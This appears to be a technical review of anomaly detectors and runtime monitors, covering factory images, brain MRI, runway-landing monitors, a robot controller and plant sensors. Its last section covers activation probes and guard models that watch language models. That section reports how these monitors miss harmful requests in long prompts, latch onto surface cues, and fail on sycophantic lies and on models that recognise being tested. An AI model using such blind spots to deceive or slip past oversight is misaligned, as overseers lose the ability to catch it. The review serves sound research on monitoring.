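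The new classifier in the table does not compare a test image with normal examples. A person writes a short description of the correct product, and a language model (GPT-5) proposes 20 ways to violate it and writes an editing instruction for each. An image editor, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, applies one instruction to each normal photograph, and human reviewers, helped by another model, discard the edits that failed. The classifier learns to tell the normal photographs from the edited ones. Its anomaly score is

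s(x) = 1 − Σ pₖ(x), summed over the normal classes k

where pₖ(x) is the probability it assigns to class k.

A product can need several normal classes. The juice bottles contain three kinds of juice, each with a matching fruit on the label. With only one normal class, a classifier could learn to accept each juice and each label separately and so miss a mismatched pair, much like the join blindness of autoencoders. Efe and Temizel automatically clustered the normal images and gave each cluster its own class, which raised the clean AUROC for juice bottles from 0.922 to 0.970.

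The fully trained classifier had an AUROC of 0.949 on clean images and 0.941 under mixed conditions, but its training images included random brightness and zoom changes over the same ranges as the test. Efe and Temizel therefore base their claim of robustness on a second version, trained without those changes, whose AUROC fell only from 0.932 to 0.925. This may be because an edited photograph largely keeps the lighting and camera position of the original, so the classifier has to rely on the parts to tell the two apart. The blur and noise that remained in the training images may also have helped, but the experiments do not isolate the cause.

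On clean images, the fully trained classifier scores 1.5 points below SALAD and 2.8 below CSAD, and the version without brightness or zoom changes scores 3.2 and 4.5 points below them. The classifier's advantage under changed conditions also depends on the product. On bags of screws, CSAD's AUROC fell from 0.999 on clean images to 0.873 under mixed conditions, close to the fully trained classifier's 0.877. Efe and Temizel accept that an older kind of detector may be better where a factory can keep its lighting and cameras steady.

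Their darkened images are also simpler than real ones, because multiplying every pixel by 0.6 doesn't add the sensor noise and uneven shadows that come with poor light. RobustAD (2025) and MVTec AD 2 (2026) contain photographs taken under real changes of conditions, including lighting, but their defects are mainly structural, such as scratches. Efe and Temizel make no claim about real changes, and they repeat a caution from RobustAD that robustness to simulated changes may not carry over to real ones.

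### Brain scans from unfamiliar scanners

Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, tested detectors on real brain scans. They used 2,976 T1-weighted and 2,972 T2-weighted scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89, taken on six scanners. T1 and T2 weighting are MRI settings that bring out different contrasts, and they trained each detector separately for each setting.

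The benchmark reports results for eight methods. Four reconstruct the image itself. The other four are feature-based: they pass the scan through a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, then either reconstruct the resulting features or compare them with stored features from healthy brains.

Frotscher and colleagues measured how well each method marked lesions with the Dice score:

Dice = 2|X ∩ Y| / (|X| + |Y|)

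X is the set of voxels the detector marks, and Y is the set experts mark. If a lesion has 1,000 voxels and the detector marks 1,000, half of them correctly, the Dice score is 0.5.

The scores ranged from about 0.03 to 0.65, though a few in the detailed results were lower. Disyre, a method that learns to remove synthetic anomalies from healthy scans, reached 0.65 for tumours on T2-weighted scans but only 0.26 on T1-weighted scans of the same patients, where the tumours stand out less. The small lesions of multiple sclerosis were even harder to detect. Disyre had the highest score for them, 0.17 on T2-weighted scans, and none of the feature-based methods exceeded 0.06.

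To isolate the effect of the scanner, Frotscher and colleagues divided a collection of stroke scans by whether the scanner had been used in training, then compared patients with similar amounts of damaged tissue. Among the patients with the most damage, three of the four reconstruction methods did significantly worse on unfamiliar scanners. Three of the four feature-based methods showed no significant loss at any lesion size. The exception was FAE, which reconstructs features and compares them with SSIM.

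The table gives average Dice scores on these stroke scans and the share of voxels flagged in scans of three groups of healthy people. The first group's scans resemble the training scans. The other two groups were scanned on stronger (3-tesla) and weaker (1.5-tesla) machines, many of which probably weren't used for the training scans.

| Method | Works on | Dice, familiar scanners | Dice, unfamiliar scanners | False positives, familiar | False positives, 3 T | False positives, 1.5 T |
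|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disyre | Image | 0.432 | 0.384 | 0.04% | 0.20% | 0.08% |
| ANDi | Image | 0.281 | 0.209 | 0.38% | 0.58% | 0.48% |
| IterMask | Image | 0.113 | 0.090 | 1.7% | 14.2% | 16.0% |
| RIAD | Image | 0.081 | 0.097 | 8.3% | 10.6% | 12.3% |
| FAE | Features | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.22% | 1.23% | 1.44% |
| UniAD | Features | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.66% | 1.01% | 1.12% |
| Reverse Distillation | Features | 0.117 | 0.130 | 1.29% | 3.16% | 7.95% |
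| PatchCore | Features | 0.148 | 0.149 | 0.03% | 0.47% | 1.84% |

Frotscher and colleagues conclude that feature-based methods are more robust to a change of scanner. The Dice scores of these methods support this, but they were low to begin with. Disyre's score fell on the unfamiliar scanners but was still more than twice that of any feature-based method.

The false positives also complicate that conclusion, because PatchCore flagged nearly 60 times as many healthy voxels on the 1.5-tesla scans as on the familiar ones, even though its Dice score hardly changed. Its false positives rose from about 320 to 18,400 per million healthy voxels. With voxels of one cubic millimetre, 18,400 false positives amount to about 18 cubic centimetres of hallucinated abnormality. Disyre's false-positive rate never exceeded 0.2%. The healthy groups also differ in the people scanned, so the scanner may not account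 for all of PatchCore's increase.

Frotscher and colleagues set each method's threshold in advance, using 92 scans that covered every type of lesion in the test. We can't tell from a false-positive rate at one fixed threshold whether the scores shifted or whether normal and abnormal scores overlapped, so we don't know from these results how much a separate threshold for each scanner would help. The threshold did matter for small lesions. PatchCore's score for multiple sclerosis on T2-weighted scans was 0.015 with the preset threshold and 0.058 with the best threshold for those patients.

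### Older brains and male brains

In a separate group of 725 healthy adults, all eight of these detectors flagged more voxels as abnormal in older people than in younger people, and more in men than in women. On T1-weighted scans, FAE flagged an average of 1.05% of voxels in men and 0.60% in women. For Disyre, the averages were 0.14% and 0.10%. Better detectors tended to show less of this bias.

Frotscher and colleagues attribute the effect of age to normal changes in the ageing brain. The training data may also contribute, because nearly three in five of the scans came from two projects that recruited only people aged 35 or younger. The detectors therefore learned what a normal brain looks like largely from young brains. A reconstruction method that gives an old brain a slightly younger shape will leave false residuals wherever the reconstruction differs from the scan.

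Higher thresholds for older people would reduce their false alarms, but would fully repair the detector only if age raised the scores of lesions as much as those of healthy tissue. If age raises only the scores of healthy tissue, the detector will miss more lesions at a higher threshold.

More training data of the same kind seems unlikely to help much. When Frotscher and colleagues trained on only 92 scans, about 3% of the original number, most methods did almost as well. But in this experiment they measured false positives only on the healthy group that resembled the training data, so the result does not rule out a benefit from adding scans from other scanners or of more old people.

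### Tests that hide a shift, and training data that are not healthy

Many published tests could not have revealed these problems. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (Mahé, Bannier and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies of detectors for brain scans. In 18 of them, at least one test used data from a single centre. About a third took their healthy training scans from the same dataset as the diseased test scans, so they did not test the detector on scans from an unfamiliar source.

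Ten of the 28 studies that reported Dice scores chose the threshold that maximised Dice on the test data, which amounts to recalibrating the detector using the correct answers. Their results therefore do not reflect any uniform shift in the detector's output scores, though such a shift would fully affect detection at a hospital that used a fixed threshold.

An AUROC computed over voxels can also be high even when a detector finds small lesions poorly, because healthy voxels far outnumber diseased ones. Mahé and colleagues cite a detector for multiple sclerosis with an AUROC of 0.886 but a Dice score of 0.173, even with the threshold chosen afterwards.

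The training data may also be at fault. The reviewed studies did not consistently report how they checked that their "healthy" scans were healthy. Mahé and colleagues, citing a 2022 experiment by Behrendt and colleagues, warn that detection can degrade significantly when only 3% of the training scans are diseased. In a training set as large as the one Frotscher and colleagues used, 3% would be about 90 people with an unnoticed lesion.

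Contamination can do similar harm when an engineer sets the threshold, even if the detector learned only from healthy scans. In the bell-curve example, suppose that 3% of the supposedly normal calibration scans contain lesions and score like the other anomalies. The engineer still sets the threshold so that 1% of the calibration scans exceed it, but nearly all of the scans above it now contain lesions. The threshold rises from 2.33 to about 3.46, and the share of anomalies that the detector catches falls from 75% to about 32%. The false-positive rate also falls, from 1% to about 0.03%.

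## Monitors in aircraft and industrial plants

In aircraft and industrial machines, the monitored model often supplies a measurement used for control. A missed error sends a wrong measurement to the controls, and a false alarm withholds a correct one. Dario and colleagues compared monitors on a runway system in which a network draws a rectangle around the runway in an image, and the aircraft's position is calculated from the runway's location in that image.

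### Conditions, inputs and internals

Dario and colleagues' first monitor uses rules to check whether a system is within its operational design domain, the conditions in which engineers specify that it should work. For the runway network, the domain is a cone of normal approaches between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and at most 10 degrees of roll. The monitor takes the distance, descent angle and roll from the aircraft's other sensors and ignores the image. The domain also requires clear daylight, but the monitor could not check this because the image collection has no weather data.

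An input monitor checks whether an image resembles the training data before the network processes it. The one in this experiment measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these values falls in the extreme tails of that property's distribution over the training images, such as the outermost 1%.

An internals monitor checks a network's activations or outputs for signs that a prediction is wrong. Many published OOD detectors work this way, but Dario and colleagues reserve the term "OOD monitor" for checks on the input alone. An alarm based on activations may mean that the image is unusual or that the network has made an error on an ordinary one. The distinction matters because a network can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones.

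### How a box-abstraction monitor works

The internals monitor in the runway experiment uses box abstraction, which Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, describe for image classifiers. An engineer builds and runs it as follows:

1. Run the trained network on its training inputs and record the values of the neurons in a late layer. Keep only the inputs that the network classifies correctly.
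2. For each class, group the recorded lists of values into clusters.
3. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These limits form a box with one side per neuron.
4. For a new input, accept the network's prediction if the neuron values lie inside at least one box for the predicted class. Otherwise, raise an alarm.

In a small example from Henzinger and colleagues, the monitor tracks the values of two neurons. Four training inputs of one class give (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). With a single cluster, the box runs from 0.3 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. The monitor rejects an input with values (0.53, 0.48), which is 0.01 from the nearest training point, but accepts one with values (0.3, 0.51), which is 0.06 from the nearest training point.

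The monitor never rejects an input that was used to build its boxes. Further training inputs, including any unnoticed bad ones, can only enlarge a box. The monitor also cannot detect an error if the neuron values fall inside a box for the predicted class.

A box can contain a lot of empty space. Suppose two neurons always have equal values between 0 and 1. The normal points form a diagonal line, but a box around them fills the whole square, including (0, 1), which no normal input produces. Four smaller boxes along the diagonal would cover only a quarter of the square. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) therefore fits one box per cluster and recommends a clustering method that discourages elongated clusters. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) uses boxes partly because they need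 less computation than more flexible shapes, though such shapes could fit the points better.

Monitoring many neurons can also cause too many false alarms. If each of 100 neurons independently leaves its range on 0.1% of normal inputs, the monitor rejects about 9.5% of normal inputs. A variant in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) can tolerate up to two neurons out of range, which would reduce the false-positive rate in this example to about 0.015%. It would also miss any error that pushes only one or two neurons out of range.

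### Measuring safety and availability

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, judge a monitor by its effect on the system. Let S be a score for the safety of what follows a prediction and M a score for progress with the mission. The model is f, the same model with its monitor is (f, m), and f* is a model that makes no errors. Averaged over all inputs,

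safety gain = S(f, m) − S(f)

residual hazard = S(f*) − S(f, m)

availability cost = M(f) − M(f, m)

For the runway network, Dario and colleagues simplify these formulas by treating each image separately and each prediction as either right or wrong. With n images,

safety gain = wrong predictions rejected / n

residual hazard = wrong predictions accepted / n

availability cost = correct predictions rejected / n

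Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate without a monitor. Safety gain and availability cost add up to the share of images that the monitor rejects. If a network misreads 200 of 1,000 images and its monitor rejects 50 of the misread images and 100 that the network read correctly, the safety gain is 5%, the residual hazard is 15% and the availability cost is 10%.

The simplified version treats every rejection as safe, but in the general version a needless rejection can reduce safety, and the safety gain can be negative. This could matter during a landing, since suddenly losing its position estimate near the ground may put an aircraft in more danger. Simulations can capture such effects. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes tests that run the same scenarios with and without a monitor, and cites a simulation-based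 evaluation for aircraft taxiing.

### Clean runway images

Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted a prediction as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true rectangles was at least 70% of the total area they covered. The error rate counts images in which the network missed the runway or hallucinated one.

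The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of rejected images that the network had misread.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internals | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
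| Operating conditions and internals | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors cut the hazard from 20.2% to 10.5%, but they also reject 39% of the images that the network reads correctly, or 31.1% of all images.

Much of the safety gain comes from rejecting so many images. The three monitors together reject 40.8% of them. Rejecting the same share at random would leave a hazard of about 12.0%, only 1.5 percentage points more than with the monitors. The network still misreads 17.7% of the images the monitors accept.

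Only the internals monitor does much better than chance. The network misreads 38% of the images this monitor rejects, compared with 20.2% of all images. The operating-conditions monitor does little better than chance because the network works almost as well outside the approach cone as inside it, even though it was trained only on images from inside. The network misreads about 22% of the images outside the cone and 20% of those inside.

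Dario and colleagues consider the monitors complementary because the monitors' combined safety gain is close to the sum of their individual gains. This is weak evidence, because the combined gain would be even closer to the sum if three monitors rejected images independently at random, at the same individual rates.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) compares a random monitor with several classifiers trained to predict, from conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast, whether an object detector would miss something on the road. The random monitor had a safety gain of 20.2%, compared with 19.3% for a decision tree and 18.5% for a simple probabilistic classifier. The trained monitors had slightly lower availability costs, about 21% against 24%. Small differences in these results mean little, because safety gain and residual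 hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but the totals range from 39.6% to 47.5%.

### Noise, fog and blur

In another test, Dario and colleagues altered the runway images in five ways, each at three strengths. The operating-conditions monitor cannot detect these changes because the aircraft's position and angle stay the same. The table gives five of the 15 results for the other two monitors.

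| Change to the images | Hazard without a monitor | Hazard left by input monitor | Availability cost of input monitor | Hazard left by internals monitor | Availability cost of internals monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, mildest | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |
| Gaussian noise, strongest | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |
| Fog, strongest | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
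| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Brightness, strongest | 60.5% | 0.0% | 39.5% | 40.1% | 9.8% |

Under the mildest noise, the input monitor rejects 99.8% of the images, although the network still reads 68.1% of them correctly. The noise probably moves the entropy or edge content of almost every image out of range, and the monitor doesn't measure whether the network can still read the image.

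Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare in practice. The system's specification also excludes fog, so rejecting foggy images is consistent with it. It is less clear whether losing the system under mild sensor noise is acceptable, because a camera that becomes slightly noisy with age could disable the system on every landing.

The internals monitor leaves a hazard of 28.0% under the mildest noise, only slightly less than the 31.9% without a monitor. It does worse than random rejection here, because the network misreads only about 25% of the images the monitor rejects. Under the strongest noise, the network misreads 82% of all images but only 36% of the rejected ones.

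The likely reason is that this monitor reads neuron values only for the rectangles that the network draws. If noise hides the runway and the network draws nothing, the monitor has no values to compare with its boxes. The input monitor works from the image itself, so it does not depend on what the network detects.

The input monitor can also miss harmful changes. Medium frosted blur nearly doubles the network's error rate, but the monitor rejects 19.4% of the blurred images, about the same share as it rejects of clean images. The blur evidently leaves the four measured properties largely within their normal ranges. Even with both monitors, the residual hazard is 27.5%.

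Dario and colleagues recommend running the input monitor first to remove clearly corrupted images, then running the internals monitor on the rest. They conclude that each monitor still reduces availability too much for safety-critical use. All the test images came from one synthetic source, so real images may give different results. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which describes an enhanced version of the runway collection, criticises earlier landing studies for typically relying on proprietary data or a single simulator.

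### A robot controller under changed conditions

A monitor can also use the internal calculations of a controller that is not a neural network. In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated one-tenth-scale model car in crossing traffic. Every 0.05 seconds, the controller plans about a second ahead by solving an optimisation problem with constraints that keep the car away from each of the other vehicles. The solution includes a multiplier for each constraint, which measures how much the plan's objective would improve if the constraint were slightly looser.

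For a car braking in a straight line, the multiplier is

λ = max(0, a_wanted − a_safe)

where a_wanted is the acceleration that the task calls for and a_safe is the highest acceleration that the safety constraint allows. If the task calls for 1 m/s² but the car has to brake at 3 m/s², λ is 4. If the car is stationary at the same distance from the obstacle, the constraint may not restrict it at all, and λ is then 0. The monitor raises an alarm when a weighted sum of the multipliers, called dual stress, rises far enough above its starting level.

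Chahine and colleagues set the alarm threshold on 500 scenarios and then kept it fixed. They compared the stress alarm with a set of 15 geometric detectors, based on distance, time to collision and required braking, which they tuned to the same limit of 10% false alarms in harmless scenarios. In 2,000 new scenarios, braking could still have prevented 309 collisions after the first moment. The stress alarm gave a timely warning of 213 of these (69%), including 85 that the geometric detectors missed. The geometric detectors together gave a timely warning of 146 (47%), including 18 that the stress alarm missed.

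The stress alarm and geometric detectors have different weaknesses. In each of six pairs of scenes, another car cut in along exactly the same path relative to the model car, but the neighbouring lane was open in one scene and blocked in the other. The stress alarm sounded only when the lane was blocked, because the model car then had no easy escape. But the alarm needs about a second of observation, and it gave no useful warning of cars crossing an intersection faster than about 2 m/s. Geometric detectors warned of those cars about four seconds ahead.

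Chahine and colleagues repeated the 2,000 scenarios under eleven changed conditions without adjusting any threshold. In the six conditions that changed the tyre grip, the car's mass or the strength of its motor and brakes, the share of preventable collisions that only the stress alarm caught was between 23.4% and 27.5%, compared with 27.5% originally.

The other five changed the sensor data through delay, noise, lost measurements or a combination of these. A delay of 0.1 seconds more than tripled the number of preventable collisions, from 309 to 969. At its normal speed of 3 m/s, the car travels 30 centimetres in that time, half the controller's target distance from obstacles. The share of collisions that only the stress alarm caught fell to 19.8%, while the share that only the geometric detectors caught rose from about 6% to 17%. When the delay was combined with noise and lost measurements,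 these shares were 17.0% and 29%.

These results show that the stress alarm still catches some collisions that the geometric detectors miss. They are weaker evidence that a frozen threshold remains suitable, because Chahine and colleagues do not report on false alarms under the changed conditions. All the traffic was simulated and moved at constant speed. Braking when the stress alarm went off prevented 82 of the 85 collisions that only this alarm had caught, but the researchers have not yet compared this with braking at other times.

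### Checking the runway's geometry

A monitor can also detect errors by checking whether measurements fit known relations between them. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway and estimate the uncertainty of each coordinate. Their monitor finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the predicted corners, then calculates where the real runway's corners would appear from that position and orientation. It rejects the prediction if the differences between the calculated and predicted corners, called residuals, are too large for the estimated uncertainty.

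In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position could produce such an image of the real runway, so the residuals were large. When Valentin and colleagues applied the same error to all their validation images, the results were clearly separate from those for ordinary predictions.

The four corners have eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknown values, so fitting those values leaves only two independent residuals that can reveal an error. If the erroneous corners match the view from another possible position and orientation, the residuals are zero. For example, if all four corners shift slightly left by the same amount, the result looks much like a correct view from an aircraft with a slightly different heading. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor cannot detect perfectly correlated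 errors.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the network's uncertainty estimates. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, using two independent, normally distributed residuals. The rate rises to about 4% if the real errors are 20% larger than estimated, and to about 32% if they are twice as large as estimated. Valentin and colleagues suggest that a safety-critical system might need to increase the estimated standard deviations by about 20%, even for images similar to the training data.

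### Combined changes in plant sensors

A plant detector also checks relations between measurements. Suppose that two sensors normally agree and a detector scores only the difference between their readings. It will detect a change in either sensor alone but miss an equal change in both, because the readings can vary in two independent ways and the residual has only one coordinate.

*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) audits a detector for a laboratory hydraulic system with 17 sensor channels. For each working cycle, the detector takes the mean, standard deviation, root mean square, minimum and maximum of every channel, 85 numbers in total. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which normal cycles vary least. A new cycle's positions along these directions are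 its residual coordinates, and its anomaly score is the sum of their squares.

With eight residual coordinates, the detector had a false-positive rate of 3.18% and flagged 82.8% of random changes to a single channel. The audit then considered groups of one to four channels that change together, and four models that diagnose the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. In 64.7% of the combinations of channel group and diagnosis, some change to the group could affect the diagnosis without changing the detector's score to first order. This calculation includes only effects proportional to the size of the change, so a larger change might still affect the score.

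The two results are compatible because a change to one channel usually disturbs its normal relation to the others, but several channels can change together without disturbing the relations the detector checks. The audit tests whether such changes are possible, not how often they occur.

Most groups in the audit contained three or four channels. Each channel can change in scale or by a constant offset, so these groups can vary in six or eight independent ways. If the detector has only four residual coordinates, at least four independent combinations of the changes in a four-channel group leave every coordinate the same to first order. These combinations lie in the detector's null space, which is analogous to the scanner's. Chebolu and colleagues found such blind spots in at least 98.9% of the cases when the detector had four or fewer coordinates.

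The groups could vary in at most eight ways, so the number of coordinates alone does not explain the 64.7% figure for eight coordinates. Some of the coordinates must respond to the same combinations of changes, so they provide fewer than eight independent checks. A detector can therefore have blind spots even if it has at least as many coordinates as there are ways for the groups to vary.

When the detector kept all 85 coordinates, the audit found no first-order blind spots. But a change in the score may be too small to raise an alarm. In the example with two sensors, the detector could also score their average, which would reveal an equal change in both. However, if the average normally ranges from 0 to 1, the threshold has to allow for that range, so a shared drift from 0.5 to 0.6 would not raise an alarm.

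A shared power supply or a change in temperature could make several sensors drift together without deliberate tampering. Researchers have also misled plant detectors with altered readings.

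## Monitors that watch language models

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal calculations as input. These calculations can reveal whether a prompt is harmful or an answer is false. A probe usually learns from labelled examples of two classes, such as harmful and harmless prompts, whereas the runway network's box monitor learned only from correct predictions.

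### From hidden vectors to a verdict

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, the hidden vector h, which also depends on the tokens before it. A linear probe reads h at one layer and gives the token the score

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w is a learned list of weights, b is a learned constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 1.5 and the score is about 0.82.

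The monitor must pool its token scores into one score for the whole text. It can use the last token's score, the average, the maximum, or a weighted average with learned weights (attention pooling). Many designs pool the sums w·h and then apply the sigmoid.

The main alternative to a probe is a classifier that reads the text, either a general language model instructed to look for harm or a guard model trained for the purpose. The classifier has to process the whole text again, whereas a probe reuses vectors that the monitored model computes anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a probe therefore needs about a million times less computation than text-reading classifiers of similar accuracy.

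### Long prompts

Suppose each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the alarm threshold, independently of the others. With maximum pooling, one such token is enough for an alarm. The false-positive rate is about 1% for prompts of 1,000 tokens, but for prompts of 100,000 tokens it is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

Averaging has the opposite problem of missing short harmful requests in long prompts. If 50 of the 100,000 tokens contain a harmful request and each raises the sum w·h by 10, the average rises by only 0.005, which is 2,000 times less. A lower threshold for long prompts would help only if the averages of harmless prompts differed by less than 0.005.

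In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured both failures. They trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and set the thresholds on short prompts. They then placed short requests before, after or among large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short coding prompts | False alarms, long coding prompts |
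|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Maximum probe, 20 scores per token | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
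| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading the text | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The first three probes looked similar on short prompts. The rolling-window probe computes a weighted average for each run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest. Averaging reduces the effect of a stray token, while a 50-token request still fills several windows completely, however long the prompt is. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones.

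The best pooling rule depends on how widely the evidence is spread. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's response could have serious consequences. Averages and attention pooling did best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that the maximum did better than the average at detecting false statements in long answers. On Mistral-Nemo, its lead grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points when the length limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens.

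Guard models also miss harmful passages in long texts. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) inserted harmful passages into harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard models, counting strict and loose settings separately. The average detection rate fell from 76.04% on 256-word inputs to 25.10% on 32,768-word inputs. When the inputs contained only copies of the harmful passage, the rate fell less, from 85.41% to 67.50%, so the harmless text accounts for most of the loss.

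Checking a long text in chunks reduces the dilution, and Chen, Wu and Hu found that it improved detection. But if a single flagged chunk triggers an alarm, false alarms accumulate as they do with maximum pooling. A text of 32,768 words contains 128 chunks of 256 words, so a false-positive rate of 1% per chunk becomes about 72% for the whole text if the errors are independent.

### Harmful requests and familiar wording

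A probe can score well in tests by recognising something that merely accompanies harmful requests, such as a topic or phrase. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from the mostly harmless instructions in Alpaca. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two other collections, AdvBench and HarmBench.

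Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having a language model replace the harmful content of prompts but keep their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. Rewording the prompts so they no longer resembled the harmful originals reduced the share flagged to between 0% and 17% on the two collections tested. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

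Few of the harmless prompts used to train these probes looked harmful, so the probes could do well in training without learning much beyond superficial cues. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions in training, such as requests to explain a past data breach. Their rolling-window probe flagged 6.71% of new harmless security questions, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. Security topics still increase false alarms, but the probe evidently detects more than the topic. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same security questions as text, flagged 14.09%.

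McKenzie and colleagues also tried to remove misleading words from their training data by discarding examples that a word-counting classifier could label too easily. Their probe still flagged a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when they deleted "emergency". The question was one of about 100 prompts written to challenge the probe, so it does not show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

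Format can mislead a probe as much as vocabulary can. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Devbunova trained one on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, then rewrote ordinary requests as benchmark questions, for example by adding four answer options. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect.

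Training on both contexts in both formats reduced the error from 94.5% to 7.2%. However, the casual "test" prompts all came from one dialogue collection, and the new probe's test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts, so the probe may have learned to recognise the groups. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one of ten probes reached an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark, but its median across four benchmarks was 0.485. The best of the ten had a median of 0.661.

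### Lies and wrong answers

McKenzie and colleagues cite *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), as evidence that probes can detect deception reliably across diverse datasets. Whether a probe also detects new kinds of deception depends on what its training examples have in common. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But every lie followed the same role-play instructions and every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so the probe may have learned to recognise the instructions, as *Rift* acknowledges.

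*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested a wider range of falsehoods on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one of five types of truth worked well on the others, but both new and previously published probes failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together was highly accurate on each, so a single probe can cover several kinds of deception if its training data include them.

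Specialised probes do not reliably solve the problem either. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 16 probes, each built for one type of deception. Only 8 ranked among the best three for their own type, compared with about 3 expected by chance. An operator who knows which type of deception to expect can benefit from a specialised probe, but cannot assume that the probe built for that type is the best one.

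A probe can also fail when the hidden vectors still contain the information it needs. Suppose correct answers differ from wrong ones along (1, 0) on one task and along (0, 1) on another. A probe with w = (1, 0) works on the first task but is useless on the second, where a probe with w = (0, 1) would work. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports this pattern for probes that predict whether an answer is correct. The probes largely failed to separate correct answers from wrong ones when the training and test tasks differed, although probes trained on the test task performed well.

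Some frozen probes do transfer. *Legible Failures* (2026) examined a probe for errors in which a model links a fact in its prompt to the wrong person or thing. On all six models tested, the probe remained a better indicator of these errors than the model's own confidence when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material changed. With two changes at once, it was better on five of the six.

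### Other languages

Language can become a misleading signal in the same way as format. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model for which an early version of the training data included translations of only the harmful examples. The model learned to treat any non-Latin script as unsafe, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. Balancing harmful and harmless examples in every language corrected this.

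Probes trained in English can appear to transfer to other languages better than they do. Earlier tests used ordinary harmless instructions, which a probe can distinguish from harmful ones by topic or phrasing. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) instead used harmless prompts that resembled harmful requests to test an English-trained probe in nine other languages. AUROC fell by less than 0.04 in high-resource languages, which have plentiful training text, but by 0.20 to 0.42 in low-resource languages.

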